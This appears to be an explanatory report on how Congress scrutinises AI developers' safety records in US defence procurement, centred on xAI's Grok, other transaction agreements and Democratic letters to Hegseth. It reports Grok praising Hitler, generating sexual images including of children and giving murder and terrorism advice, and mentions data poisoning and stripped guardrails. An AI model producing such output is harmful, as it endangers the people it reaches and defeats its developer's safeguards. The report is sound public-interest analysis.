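# Congressional scrutiny of AI developers' safety records in US defence procurement

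## How the Pentagon buys commercial AI models and where Congress comes in

Since 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has bought access to general-purpose AI models from companies that also sell them to the public. Members of Congress have asked whether the department examined those companies' safety records before buying. A developer's safety record is what outsiders know about its models' harmful outputs, its security failures, the testing it has done, and the safeguards and incident reports it has published. The dispute is about who should judge the developers, on what evidence, and at what point in the purchase.

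On July 14, 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had praised Adolf Hitler in some answers after an update on July 7, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025). *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported both the agreements and the antisemitic posts.

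The office did not mention the posts in its announcement. It described frontier AI companies in general as pioneers in handling both the benefits and the risks of the technology. Officials may well have chosen xAI before Grok's posts appeared, since a week is a short time in procurement, but they still announced the award afterwards. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat, later cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI contract "came out of nowhere". Whether anyone was obliged to look at Grok's behaviour first depends on the legal form of the purchase.

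### What the department bought in 2025

The department wanted frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Task Force Lima had studied generative AI for almost 18 months before the department settled on it as an area of investment, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). The 2025 awards were for "agentic" work, in which the software takes actions as well as producing text. For example, an agent can draft a holiday itinerary and then book the hotel with the traveller's credit card.

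OpenAI received its award first, in mid-June 2025, and the other three companies followed a month later. The companies offered different things. Google planned to supply its AI chips, its Agentspace software and access to its US data centres, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. Anthropic said it would build prototypes tuned on defence data and help the department anticipate hostile uses of AI. OpenAI wrote mostly about administration (health care for service members, purchasing data, cyber defence) and said every use had to fit its usage policies. The department's notice of the OpenAI award was broader, covering "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

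The $200 million figures are ceilings, and the one award with a detailed public record suggests that spending stayed far below them. The department committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, last modified at the end of March 2026, still shows about $2 million, with the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. At first, then, the agreements probably mattered less for the money than for the relationship they opened and the route they offered to larger orders.

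The department was already relying on commercial AI companies in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, but seven years later it was among the four winners. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, was one of the platforms through which the department gave its staff access to AI models.

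### From award to classified network

Even after a company wins an award, its model cannot run on a military network until a designated official accepts the risk and signs an authorization. For cloud services, the department sorts networks into Impact Levels by how sensitive their information is. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and Level 7 covers more restricted material.

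This authorization is a real check on security. Reviewers look at who can log in, how the system encrypts and separates data, and how its operator detects intrusions. The department designed the process for software in general, and a system can pass even if its model is prone to false or extremist answers. A developer's history of security failures could plausibly come up at this stage, but there is no obvious place to consider its history of harmful outputs.

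A model can also reach classified users when its developer doesn't hold the main contract. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks through Palantir, a defence software company, when Anthropic won its 2025 award. A rule that required scrutiny of developers only when they sign with the department directly would not cover models supplied this way.

Most staff access these models through GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's own AI platform. It opened for unclassified work in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. The department announced the same month that it would add xAI's models. Within five months, more than 1.3 million people in the department had used the platform, according to the department's May 1, 2026 release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. They had written tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents.

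That release was mainly about classified work. It announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the department named seven companies in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later. Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute over the limits it wanted on military use.

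xAI does not appear under its own name because it had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, describes the supplier as "SpaceX (which now includes xAI)". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, a briefing by Congress's own nonpartisan research staff, simply lists xAI among the companies whose models the department had accepted for classified systems. The change of name has a practical side for anyone judging suppliers by their records. SpaceX has a long history as a defence contractor, and a buyer who looks up SpaceX will find rockets and satellites well before finding Grok.

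The companies on the list also differ so much that a "safety record" would have to mean something different for each. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop frontier models. Amazon Web Services and Oracle are there largely as cloud hosts, NVIDIA is best known for chips, and Reflection is a start-up with a short public history.

The May agreements allow "lawful operational use", so the limit is whatever the law permits. The release does not include prices or the legal form of the agreements. MeriTalk reported that neither the department nor the companies had published the texts when Warren wrote to them in July 2026.

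### Where a supplier's record can enter

In an ordinary federal purchase, the law has officials consider the supplier's history at two points, which the Congressional Research Service (2015) described in a report on past performance. Before signing a contract, the contracting officer must find that the company is "responsible", which requires, among other things, a satisfactory performance record. When several companies compete, officials may also have to score each bidder's past performance alongside its price and technical offer, and a losing bidder can protest that the agency got the scoring wrong. After the work, officials rate the contractor in a shared database that later buyers can read.

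These checks, as agencies usually apply them, probably would not have stopped the xAI award. Past performance mostly means whether a company delivered earlier contracts on time, at the agreed cost and to the agreed standard. A newcomer has little of that history, and federal law bars agencies from rating a bidder up or down for having no past-performance information. The responsibility finding also covers a company's integrity and business ethics, but contracting officers have broad discretion over it and tend to think of fraud or unpaid taxes. A chatbot's public posts do not fit easily into either check. The ordinary rules would still have required an official to make a finding about xAI and leave a record of it.

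The 2025 awards, however, were mostly or entirely outside those rules. The department's June 2025 notice describes OpenAI's award as a "prototype, other transaction agreement", and Anthropic described its own in nearly the same words. The evidence for Google and xAI is thinner. The Decoder and Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* both reported that all four deals took this form, but the department's July announcement calls them "contract awards" without giving the type. The trade press is very likely right, because all four awards came from the same office, under the same programme and with the same ceiling.

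An other transaction agreement is a binding contract that is exempt from most procurement law. Congress created these agreements in 1958 so that the new space agency, NASA, could move quickly, and extended them to the Department of Defense in 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 report *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, lawmakers in the late 1990s wanted the department to use them only in exceptional cases, but by the defence act for fiscal year 2018 they were telling it to prefer them for prototypes and research. The argument for these agreements, which fits AI developers almost perfectly, is that the department needs products from companies with a large civilian business, and those companies will not take on the accounting and paperwork of a normal defence contract.

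This flexibility means that the supplier checks are no longer legally required. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) tells officials that neither the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government buying, nor the department's own source selection procedures apply when they choose a supplier. Officials therefore have no duty under the regulation to make a responsibility finding or score past performance. The governing statutes prescribe no evaluation method, and the guide suggests short papers, product demonstrations and even pitches in the style of the television show *Shark Tank*. Competitors also have less recourse, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, will hear a complaint that an agency used this authority improperly but will not review the choice of winner.

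Department officials can still read about Grok, ask xAI hard questions and weigh anything they like. But the department has no duty to weigh a supplier's conduct or to record that it did, so members of Congress have had to ask about it.

The guide lists obligations that still apply: rules on classified and controlled information, bans on certain products and suppliers (Chinese telecommunications equipment is the best-known case), and a requirement that officials be able to exclude companies on a restricted list for national security systems. These rules protect information and keep out suspect suppliers, but they don't cover a domestic company whose product behaves badly in public.

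*Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the statute in the U.S. Code, adds stricter conditions for more expensive agreements. For a prototype agreement expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the deal meets one of four entry conditions and that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Neither requirement mentions safety. The entry conditions concern who takes part and who pays. One is that a "nontraditional" contractor plays a significant role, which roughly means a company that has not recently done defence work under the government's full cost accounting rules. The public record of OpenAI's award shows that it qualified in this way.

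The department must also notify the congressional defence committees 30 days before making an agreement worth more than $500 million. DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the department's training university for buyers, states that officials count each agreement separately when they work out which approvals it needs. The four awards could together have reached $800 million, but each was capped at $200 million, well below the threshold, so this statute gave Congress no right to advance notice.

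The same law lets the department award a much larger follow-on production contract without a new competition, if it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded. If the contract is worth more than $100 million, the department must tell the defence committees, but only at the time of the award. A prototype counts as successful if it met the project's main technical goals, satisfied the measures of success written into the agreement, or produced an unexpectedly good result. Officials could include safety tests in those measures without a new law, but they would have to choose to, and an outsider would have to see the agreement to know whether they had.

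The House Armed Services Committee observed in 2023 that the department does not issue its usual performance ratings for other transaction agreements, because the rating system depends on the procurement rulebook. Venable's *Past Performance Ratings for Other Transaction Agreements* (2023), a law firm's note, quotes the passage. The committee was worried that small companies had no ratings to show for good work, and it ordered a study of whether ratings could be added without slowing the agreements down. The lack of ratings also helps a developer whose model performs badly in a prototype, because an official considering that developer for an ordinary contract two years later will find no standard rating to consult.

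Venable also cites a review of eight reports by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. The reports made 19 findings in total about how agencies managed these agreements. Some agencies had committed money on incomplete documents, and some had failed to keep proper records of awards. The findings covered several agencies and predate the AI awards. Good records still matter, because where no rule requires a formal finding about the supplier, the award file may be the only evidence that anyone examined the supplier.

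### The committees and the yearly defence bill

Congress oversees this mainly through three pairs of committees, each with one in the House and one in the Senate. The Armed Services Committees write defence policy and oversee the department's programmes, including how it buys. The defence subcommittees of the Appropriations Committees decide how much money the department gets and can attach conditions to it. The Intelligence Committees oversee the spy agencies, several of which are part of the department and use the same classified networks.

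The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees, and the chair controls the hearings and the agenda. The ranking member, who is the senior member from the other party, can question witnesses and propose amendments but normally cannot issue a subpoena alone. Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, which is why much of the scrutiny of AI suppliers came in letters from Democrats, which the department could answer fully, partly or not at all.

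The committees' most dependable tool is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorizes spending. Each Armed Services Committee drafts a version, amends it in a session called a markup and sends it to its own chamber. Negotiators then merge the two versions, both chambers vote on the merged bill, and the president signs it, usually in December. A separate appropriations law provides the money. The committees also publish reports alongside their bills that direct the department to study or explain something. The 2023 request about performance ratings came from one of these reports.

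Congress can also use defence bills to put stronger pressure on the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions as they stood in July 2026 and reads both as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version contained many reporting requirements and restricted some officials' travel until they met set objectives.

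Because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, members often try to attach narrower defence proposals to it, and proposals on AI suppliers are natural candidates. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward a bill to make the Pentagon's largest AI contractors report security problems and worrying model behaviour (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The requirements would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, once they had won the work.

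## The case for judging a supplier by its safety record

Some Democrats in Congress want scrutiny to start earlier than it would under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, so that a developer's past failures count before it receives a defence award or access to classified networks. They argued for this mainly in four letters about xAI and Grok, sent to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth between July 2025 and March 2026.

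The signatories asked Hegseth what the department had checked and who would answer for mistakes, but none asked him outright to cancel the xAI deal. Outside Congress, a coalition of more than 30 civic groups went further and urged the White House budget office to suspend Grok throughout the government, according to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). The signatories' request is easier to defend because it requires only that officials look at a developer's record before they buy and can show afterwards that they did.

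### Why past conduct might count

When the department buys a truck, engineers can specify what it must do, drive it over rough ground and measure the result. A general-purpose model is harder to test because its users can ask it anything, and even a long test covers a small sample of what they will ask. The developer may also replace the model a few months later. So the buyer has to rely partly on the developer's habits, in particular how carefully it tests before a release and whether it tells customers when something goes wrong. Those habits probably change more slowly than the models do.

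Grok's posts of July 2025 are evidence about xAI's habits. Representative Laura Friedman of California and nine other House Democrats described the events in a letter, which her office published in *Rep. Friedman Leads Jewish House Members Demanding Answers on $200M Pentagon Contract* (2025). Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had significantly improved Grok, and on July 8 the chatbot was calling itself "MechaHitler". Although an inventory tool is unlikely to start praising Hitler, a logistics officer has reason to worry about a supplier that can release an update with such an effect and apparently not notice until the public does. If xAI can change the military's copy just as easily, the next bad update may be harder to notice and do more harm.

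Warren (2026) drew a comparison with security clearances in her letter to Hegseth of March 15, reminding him that the department strictly vets people and contractors before they can handle classified information. Even if an applicant has never leaked anything, investigators look at past conduct, including debts and drug use that may have nothing to do with the job, as a sign of how far they can trust the person. It would be odd to ask less of a company whose software will read the same documents. But investigators also consider how long ago the trouble was and what the applicant has done since, and a fair rule for developers would have to do the same. Friedman's group allowed for this when it asked whether the department could confirm that xAI had dealt with the root causes of the posts.

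The argument is stronger if the department does less testing itself, because it then depends more on the developer's testing and has to know how good that testing has been. In DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*, experts pointed to recent cuts at the department's office for operational testing and doubted whether the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office still had anyone working on responsible AI. Warren later cited a Wall Street Journal report that the department's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and had left partly because safety had become an afterthought. This argument about testing is perhaps the most persuasive part of the case, because it holds even if Grok is no worse than its rivals.

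Safety problems are also harder to deal with when officials discover them late, because removing a model is slow once staff have built their work around it. When the department ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's tools in March 2026, after the dispute over limits on use, it gave them 180 days, as Warren (2026) noted in a separate letter of March 23. Checking beforehand would have taken little effort in xAI's case. The "MechaHitler" posts were six days old when the department announced the award, and Fortune (2025) mentioned them in its report the same day. Officials could have delayed one of the four announcements for a few weeks, asked xAI what had gone wrong, and recorded its answer.

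### Four letters to Hegseth

Friedman's group, all of them Jewish Democrats, wrote first. They were mainly worried about Musk's control over Grok, and asked whether the department had verified for itself that he could not change the government's version on his own. They also asked whether changes to the model's behaviour needed the department's approval, and whether anyone had independently audited Grok since July 8.

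Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a wider range of concerns in her letter of September 10, 2025, which her office summarized in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). She cited Grok's output and also asked about Musk's time in government, when he helped lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Like Friedman's group, she objected to the original award.

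The next two letters came after the department had decided to use Grok more widely. On January 12, 2026, Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that Grok would join Google's model on the department's network. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and five Democratic colleagues responded with a letter on February 9, which his office announced in *Sen. Ossoff, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense's Use of AI*. Two weeks later, Axios reported that xAI and the department had agreed to use Grok in classified systems, and Warren wrote again. Her office released that letter a day later in *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026).

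| Letter | What prompted it | Evidence cited | Risk alleged | Answers and documents requested | Deadline and public reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and nine House colleagues, July 18, 2025 | The award of up to $200 million, announced 4 days earlier | Posts of July 8: praise of Hitler, antisemitic tropes, rape fantasies and instructions for assault | Musk could alter the government's Grok or see sensitive material | Verification that he cannot; safeguards against unauthorized changes; any independent audit | No deadline; no known reply |
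| Warren, September 10, 2025 | The same award, announced 58 days earlier | Antisemitic posts; factual errors; advice on murder and terrorism; xAI's late entry; Musk's government role | Poor military decisions; misuse of government data; dependence on one supplier | Any talks with Musk; any DOGE review; scope of work; plans for Grok; who is accountable | September 24, 2025; no known reply |
| Ossoff and five Senate colleagues, February 9, 2026 | Hegseth's speech at SpaceX, 28 days earlier | Holocaust denial; racist output; fake pornographic images, including of children | Extremist or sexual output at work; exposure of service members' data | Whether officials reviewed the incidents and compared Grok with other models; data protections; outside access to prompts and logs | March 2, 2026; no known reply |
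| Warren, March 15, 2026 | The classified-systems deal, reported 20 days earlier | Harmful output; exposed chats; weakness to data poisoning; warnings from inside the government | Leaks of classified information; cyberattack; wrong targeting decisions | The agreement; communications with Musk and xAI; safeguards; testing done | March 30, 2026; no known reply |

The central question is whether the department reviewed any of the earlier incidents before Hegseth made his announcement, and Ossoff and his colleagues asked it most directly. They also asked whether the department had fully compared Grok with other generative AI systems. A yes or no to either question would have settled a good deal, and neither answer seems likely to involve military secrets. In March, Warren similarly asked whether Grok had gone through the test and evaluation process that she described as typical of every other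 kind of defence purchase.

The department may have answered some of this in private. When DefenseScoop asked in September 2025 whether Hegseth would reply to Warren, a spokesperson said only that the department "responds directly to the author" of a congressional letter. Neither side appears to have published a reply to any of the four letters. By July 2026 Warren (2026) was complaining of the department's "continued refusal" to answer Congress or the public. That complaint was mainly about contract terms and limits on use, but it suggests she had not received full answers about Grok.

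A lawsuit about air pollution produced a partial public answer to one of Warren's March questions. She had asked whether the department planned to put Grok into critical operational systems and, if so, what would stop it contributing to mistaken targeting. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI over the gas turbines it was running, and in June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a sworn statement in the case. He said Grok was already in use within Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, according to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. He also said Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran.

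Stanley credited the Maven system as a whole with the 2,000 strikes and praised the efficiency that Grok had added. He did not say when Grok joined the system, which had earlier run on Anthropic's Claude, so Grok's share in the strikes is unclear. The headline of eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* therefore goes a little further than his statement supports. Still, Warren had learned that Grok was in an operational system used for targeting, though her question about safeguards remained unanswered. The department had volunteered this information to a court in support of the government's intervention on xAI's side, which makes it harder to argue that the subject was too sensitive to discuss with a senator on the Armed Services Committee.

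### Which evidence is about safety

Together, the letters mix at least six kinds of evidence. Some of it concerns whether Grok is safe to use, and some concerns whether xAI won its award fairly or whether Musk had a conflict of interest. These issues can overlap, but they call for different remedies. The department could rerun a flawed competition and still end up with the same unsafe model, or it could find nothing wrong with a model whose maker should never have been considered for the award.

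Offensive output takes up the most space in the four letters. All of them mention antisemitic content, and the later two add sexual images. In March Warren cited researchers' estimate that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children, and noted that state attorneys general and US allies had opened investigations. This is safety evidence, though the risk it points to for military planners is indirect. It matters most as a pattern. One bad week in July 2025 might have been an accident, but a different and much larger failure six months later suggests that xAI had not learned to check its releases. The civic groups likewise described Grok's failures as "persistent and escalating".

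Missing safeguards against dangerous requests are closer to what people usually mean by AI safety. Both of Warren's letters quote a February 2025 Vox article in which Kelsey Piper wrote that Grok would readily give advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks. DefenseScoop also repeated a comparison from The Verge, which reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed new protections because their models were getting close to being able to help someone make biological or chemical weapons, while xAI had not mentioned any such protections. A military buyer might disagree with Warren about what counts as a fault, because soldiers ask about weapons and attacks as part of their work and a model that often refuses is a nuisance. But no commander needs a model that will help any user with nerve agents, and the absence of a protection is some evidence of how the developer works, even if the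 department would have switched that protection off.

Data leaks are the evidence most clearly relevant to classified work. Warren cited a BBC report of August 2025 that hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations had turned up in Google's search results. That leak involved a consumer product and could not happen in the same way on a classified network, which has no connection to Google, but it still shows carelessness with users' data. Warren also raised "data poisoning", in which someone feeds a model false or slanted material to corrupt its output. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told The Wall Street Journal that it was more vulnerable to this than other models. Poisoning could be worse than a leak for an intelligence analyst, because nobody may notice that the answers are wrong.

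The letters contain more questions than findings about safety documentation. Warren wrote in March that it was unclear what assurances xAI had given about security and data handling, and whether the department had evaluated them before granting access. The criticism is fair, but it applies to the department at least as much as to xAI, which may have supplied extensive documentation. DefenseScoop reported in September 2025 that the department had posted no public contracting records for any of the four frontier AI deals, so outsiders knew equally little about what Google or Anthropic had supplied.

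Doubts about how xAI entered the competition are about fairness. According to Hayden Field's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, in The Verge, Warren cited reports that xAI was a late addition under the Trump administration and that nobody had considered it for such work before March 2025. The other companies had been under discussion for months. A late entrant can have a safe product, so the timing is not direct evidence about Grok's safety. It could matter indirectly if officials skipped checks to fit xAI in, but nobody has shown that they did.

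Musk's access to government data is a conflict-of-interest matter. As a special government employee, he could see sensitive information about contracts and personnel, and Warren was concerned, according to MeriTalk, that his companies had benefited from "unparalleled access" to the department's data. She also raised the possibility that Musk could use the agreement to collect service members' personal data and train Grok on it. This is also a safety concern, because it involves where military data goes. The Ossoff group raised it without relying on Musk's motives, asking whether X, SpaceX or any other outside party would be able to see the department's prompts and Grok's answers.

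Friedman's main question, whether Musk could change the government's Grok by himself, is about security, though it can look like another conflict-of-interest complaint because it names him. Any customer for sensitive software should know who can alter it and whether an alteration triggers a review, whoever owns it.

Warren's requests focused more on safety in March than in September. Of the five September requests that her office listed, two were about Musk's possible influence on the award, and only the one about accountability for failures was directly about safety. Of her ten requests in March, only one was specifically about contacts with Musk and his representatives, and most of the others concerned leaks, attacks, testing or military use. The March letter is therefore the better model for anyone who wants suppliers judged on safety. The September letter is easier to dismiss as part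 of her long quarrel with Musk.

### Whether the letters came in time

Each of the four letters came after the decision it questioned. Friedman's group responded fastest, sending its letter four days after the decision, while Warren's first letter came 58 days after. The Ossoff letter came four weeks after Hegseth's speech, and the department had already said in December 2025 that it planned to introduce Grok. Warren's second letter came 20 days after the first report of the classified deal.

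Members of Congress could hardly have responded sooner to the original award. The department did not have to give Congress advance notice of agreements that size, and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI announced its contract on the same Monday as the department. A member who wanted to object beforehand would have had to guess that xAI was a candidate.

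Two earlier letters came close to addressing developers' safety records. In one, sent on May 28, 2025, 47 days before the awards, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth how the department would protect government data and avoid depending on a single AI supplier, according to her office's *Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting, Pushes for Competition* (2025). Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting* (2025) connected the letter with the spread of Grok in the federal government, where DOGE staff were using it to analyse data. Warren focused on competition and did not ask about any developer's safety record.

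The other letter was about Grok's behaviour but went to the company rather than the department. On July 11, three days before the award, Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Tom Suozzi and Republican Don Bacon led a letter to Musk about the antisemitic and violent posts, according to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025). Members of both parties had therefore raised concerns about Grok in writing before the department announced the deal.

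The letters look better timed in light of the decisions that followed them. Hegseth had the Ossoff letter for two weeks before Axios reported the classified deal, and that report came a week before the senators' deadline. The department appears to have widened Grok's access while a written question about Grok's past incidents was still open. Warren's March letter arrived 47 days before the department announced its agreements with SpaceX and seven other companies for classified networks. Each time, officials went ahead after receiving the objections. They may have considered the objections carefully and found them weak, but they have not said so in public.

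Grok reached GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, 203 days after the Ossoff letter. Ordinary technical and security work is a likelier explanation for the delay than pressure from the senators. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT went live on the platform the same day, and none of the four letters had questioned ChatGPT. Both products had cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The platform is open to about three million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

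Civilian agencies were adopting Grok too. Wilkinson reported in October 2026 that the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for a high-level government cloud authorization and that the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services were using Grok to varying degrees. The letters have had very little effect on purchases so far. For those who share the view behind them, this shows that someone inside the department has to check a supplier's safety record before the award, because a member of Congress who learns of the deal from a press release is too late.

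### Whether the scrutiny is selective

All 17 people who signed the four letters are Democrats, and all four letters target xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, had recently been a senior adviser to a Republican president. Warren had criticized Musk for years. In September 2025 her press secretary told DefenseScoop that she had so far written to Hegseth only about xAI, and not about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which had won awards under the same programme on the same terms. A defender of the department could reasonably say that the letters are a campaign against Musk, with safety added as an argument.

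Parts of the correspondence encourage that reading. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* reported that Friedman's group also attacked the department for defending its press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, over her own posts. Those posts have no bearing on whether Grok is fit for military use. In October 2026, Representative Jamie Raskin, who signed the group's letter, and Representative Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump about his reported use of Grok, which they called a "Hitler-friendly chatbot". Such language makes a Republican committee chair less likely to take up the underlying questions.

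Warren anticipated the objection. In her September letter, she acknowledged that three other companies had won awards but called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling". Only some of her reasons support that. Her office conceded that factual errors are common to all generative AI, so Grok's errors do not set it apart. Musk's invitation to X users to help train Grok with facts they considered politically incorrect is more unusual. The July posts also set xAI apart, because no other winner had a comparable incident in the week before the award. The questions about Musk's time in government applied to no other supplier, but they concern conflict of interest, which is a separate issue from product safety.

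Members of both parties disliked what Grok had done. Bacon helped lead the House letter of July 11, and Ossoff's office mentions a bipartisan group of senators who pressed Musk that summer. Yet no Republican signed any of the four letters to Hegseth. The simplest explanation is that a Republican takes very little political risk by criticizing a chatbot for praising Hitler, but more by questioning a purchase by a Republican administration. The July 18 letter also has a more innocent explanation, since its signatories wrote as a group of Jewish Democrats.

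Warren has also looked at other AI companies, but on different grounds. She and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, sponsored a bill to promote competition in all of the department's AI and cloud purchases, which her office announced two months before the awards (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). In her letter of March 23, 2026, she defended Anthropic's contractual limits on military use and criticized OpenAI for accepting weaker ones. The charge that she only goes after Musk is therefore wrong, but a narrower one holds. In these letters she asked about the other developers' contracts and market power, but xAI was the only company for which she asked whether past failures should have made the department hesitate.

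This weakens the case for judging suppliers by their records, because an official who reads only one company's record cannot tell whether it is the worst. The problem is easy to fix. Seven of Warren's ten March requests would make sense for any supplier if the name were changed, including those for the agreement itself, the safeguards against leaks and the testing done. The other three concern Musk's communications and officials' warnings about Grok. Officials could also hold every bidder to the Trump administration's own requirements for AI that the government buys, which the civic groups used to assess Grok.

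Even then, public records would not be fully comparable. Grok answers people in public on X, where anyone can copy and share a bad reply, while most conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are private. A developer that publishes its own incidents may also look worse than one that keeps quiet. Officials who counted scandals would partly be measuring each company's visibility. For this reason, the most useful item in Warren's March letter may be the reported National Security Agency review, which is said to have found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in other models.

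## The case for fast adoption with the Pentagon as judge

The department has published no point-by-point answer to the letters about Grok, but its officials have explained in orders, speeches and hearings why they want to choose AI suppliers quickly and by themselves. They argue that rivals will not wait, that having several suppliers is safer than relying on one, that the department can test models for its own uses, and that the law and the chain of command already limit how anyone uses those models. If they are right, a model's results in those tests should count for more than its worst posts on a public website, and a senator who delays a purchase may leave troops with worse tools.

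### Why officials fear delay

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told a Senate subcommittee on May 19, 2026 that without a dominant lead in technology, "American servicemembers will pay the price in combat". China worried him most, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). He said Chinese developers copy American models cheaply through distillation, training a new model on a stronger one's answers, and then remove the technical guardrails so that the copy could help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. He also said the Chinese government can order its AI companies to build whatever it wants, while the department has to negotiate with American ones.

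At the same hearing Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, the subcommittee's ranking member, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in AI. Bringing an AI system onto classified networks once took 18 months or more, according to industry participants cited by PYMNTS, and now reportedly takes less than three. With a lead that short, a model approved under the old process could reach American analysts after China had built something as good. This is the department's best argument for haste, though it supports quicker checks and doesn't show that fewer are needed.

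The department's AI chief cited the war with Iran as proof that the approach works. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee on May 14 that the Maven targeting system and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. He gave no error rate, which would help in weighing reports of failures in the field.

Stanley also estimated that the Chinese state had invested $150–300 billion in the energy and computing behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal spending. That comparison leaves out private money, which by his figures came to more than $400 billion for AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, so the United States is hardly being outspent. The department's difficulty is getting privately built technology to its staff, and Stanley proposed solving this by buying from commercial developers instead of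 competing with them.

### Several suppliers instead of one

Michael told Fortune (2026) why he began to worry about depending on a single developer. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the department had authorized for classified work. He asked himself what would happen if the software went down during a fight, or if "some guardrail picked up" and the model refused. He took the question to Hegseth and said it became a "whoa moment for the whole leadership". His argument was also about safety, because a model could stop working when someone's life depended on it.

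The department responded by signing more suppliers. The War Department said in its May 1 release that it would build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Different models are also good at different things. According to Rev's transcript *Military Innovation Hearing*, Stanley answered "No" when Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked whether any one large language model did everything users needed.

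Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked why a department that wanted variety had shut out Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Michael replied that the other suppliers had accepted the department's terms, and that a system its maker could switch off was "a nonviable product for the warfighter". His reply is consistent with wanting variety, since a supplier that may withdraw at a bad moment adds little to reliability. But adding suppliers does not make any one of them safe, and each new one gives the department another model to test and then retest at every update.

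### Hegseth's January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the AI acceleration strategy on January 9, 2026, and the department released it three days later. In the six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he ordered the whole organization to become an "AI-first" force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth therefore accepted that the models might misbehave and judged delay to be worse, though he did not explain how he had weighed the two.

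Some of the orders affect which suppliers win contracts. Hegseth told the AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. He made "model objectivity" another, with benchmarks due in 90 days, because he wanted no models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. He set no such criterion for a developer's safety record, but a truthfulness benchmark, taken literally, could flag a chatbot that denies the Holocaust if officials chose to use it that way. He also gave the department's head of acquisition 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

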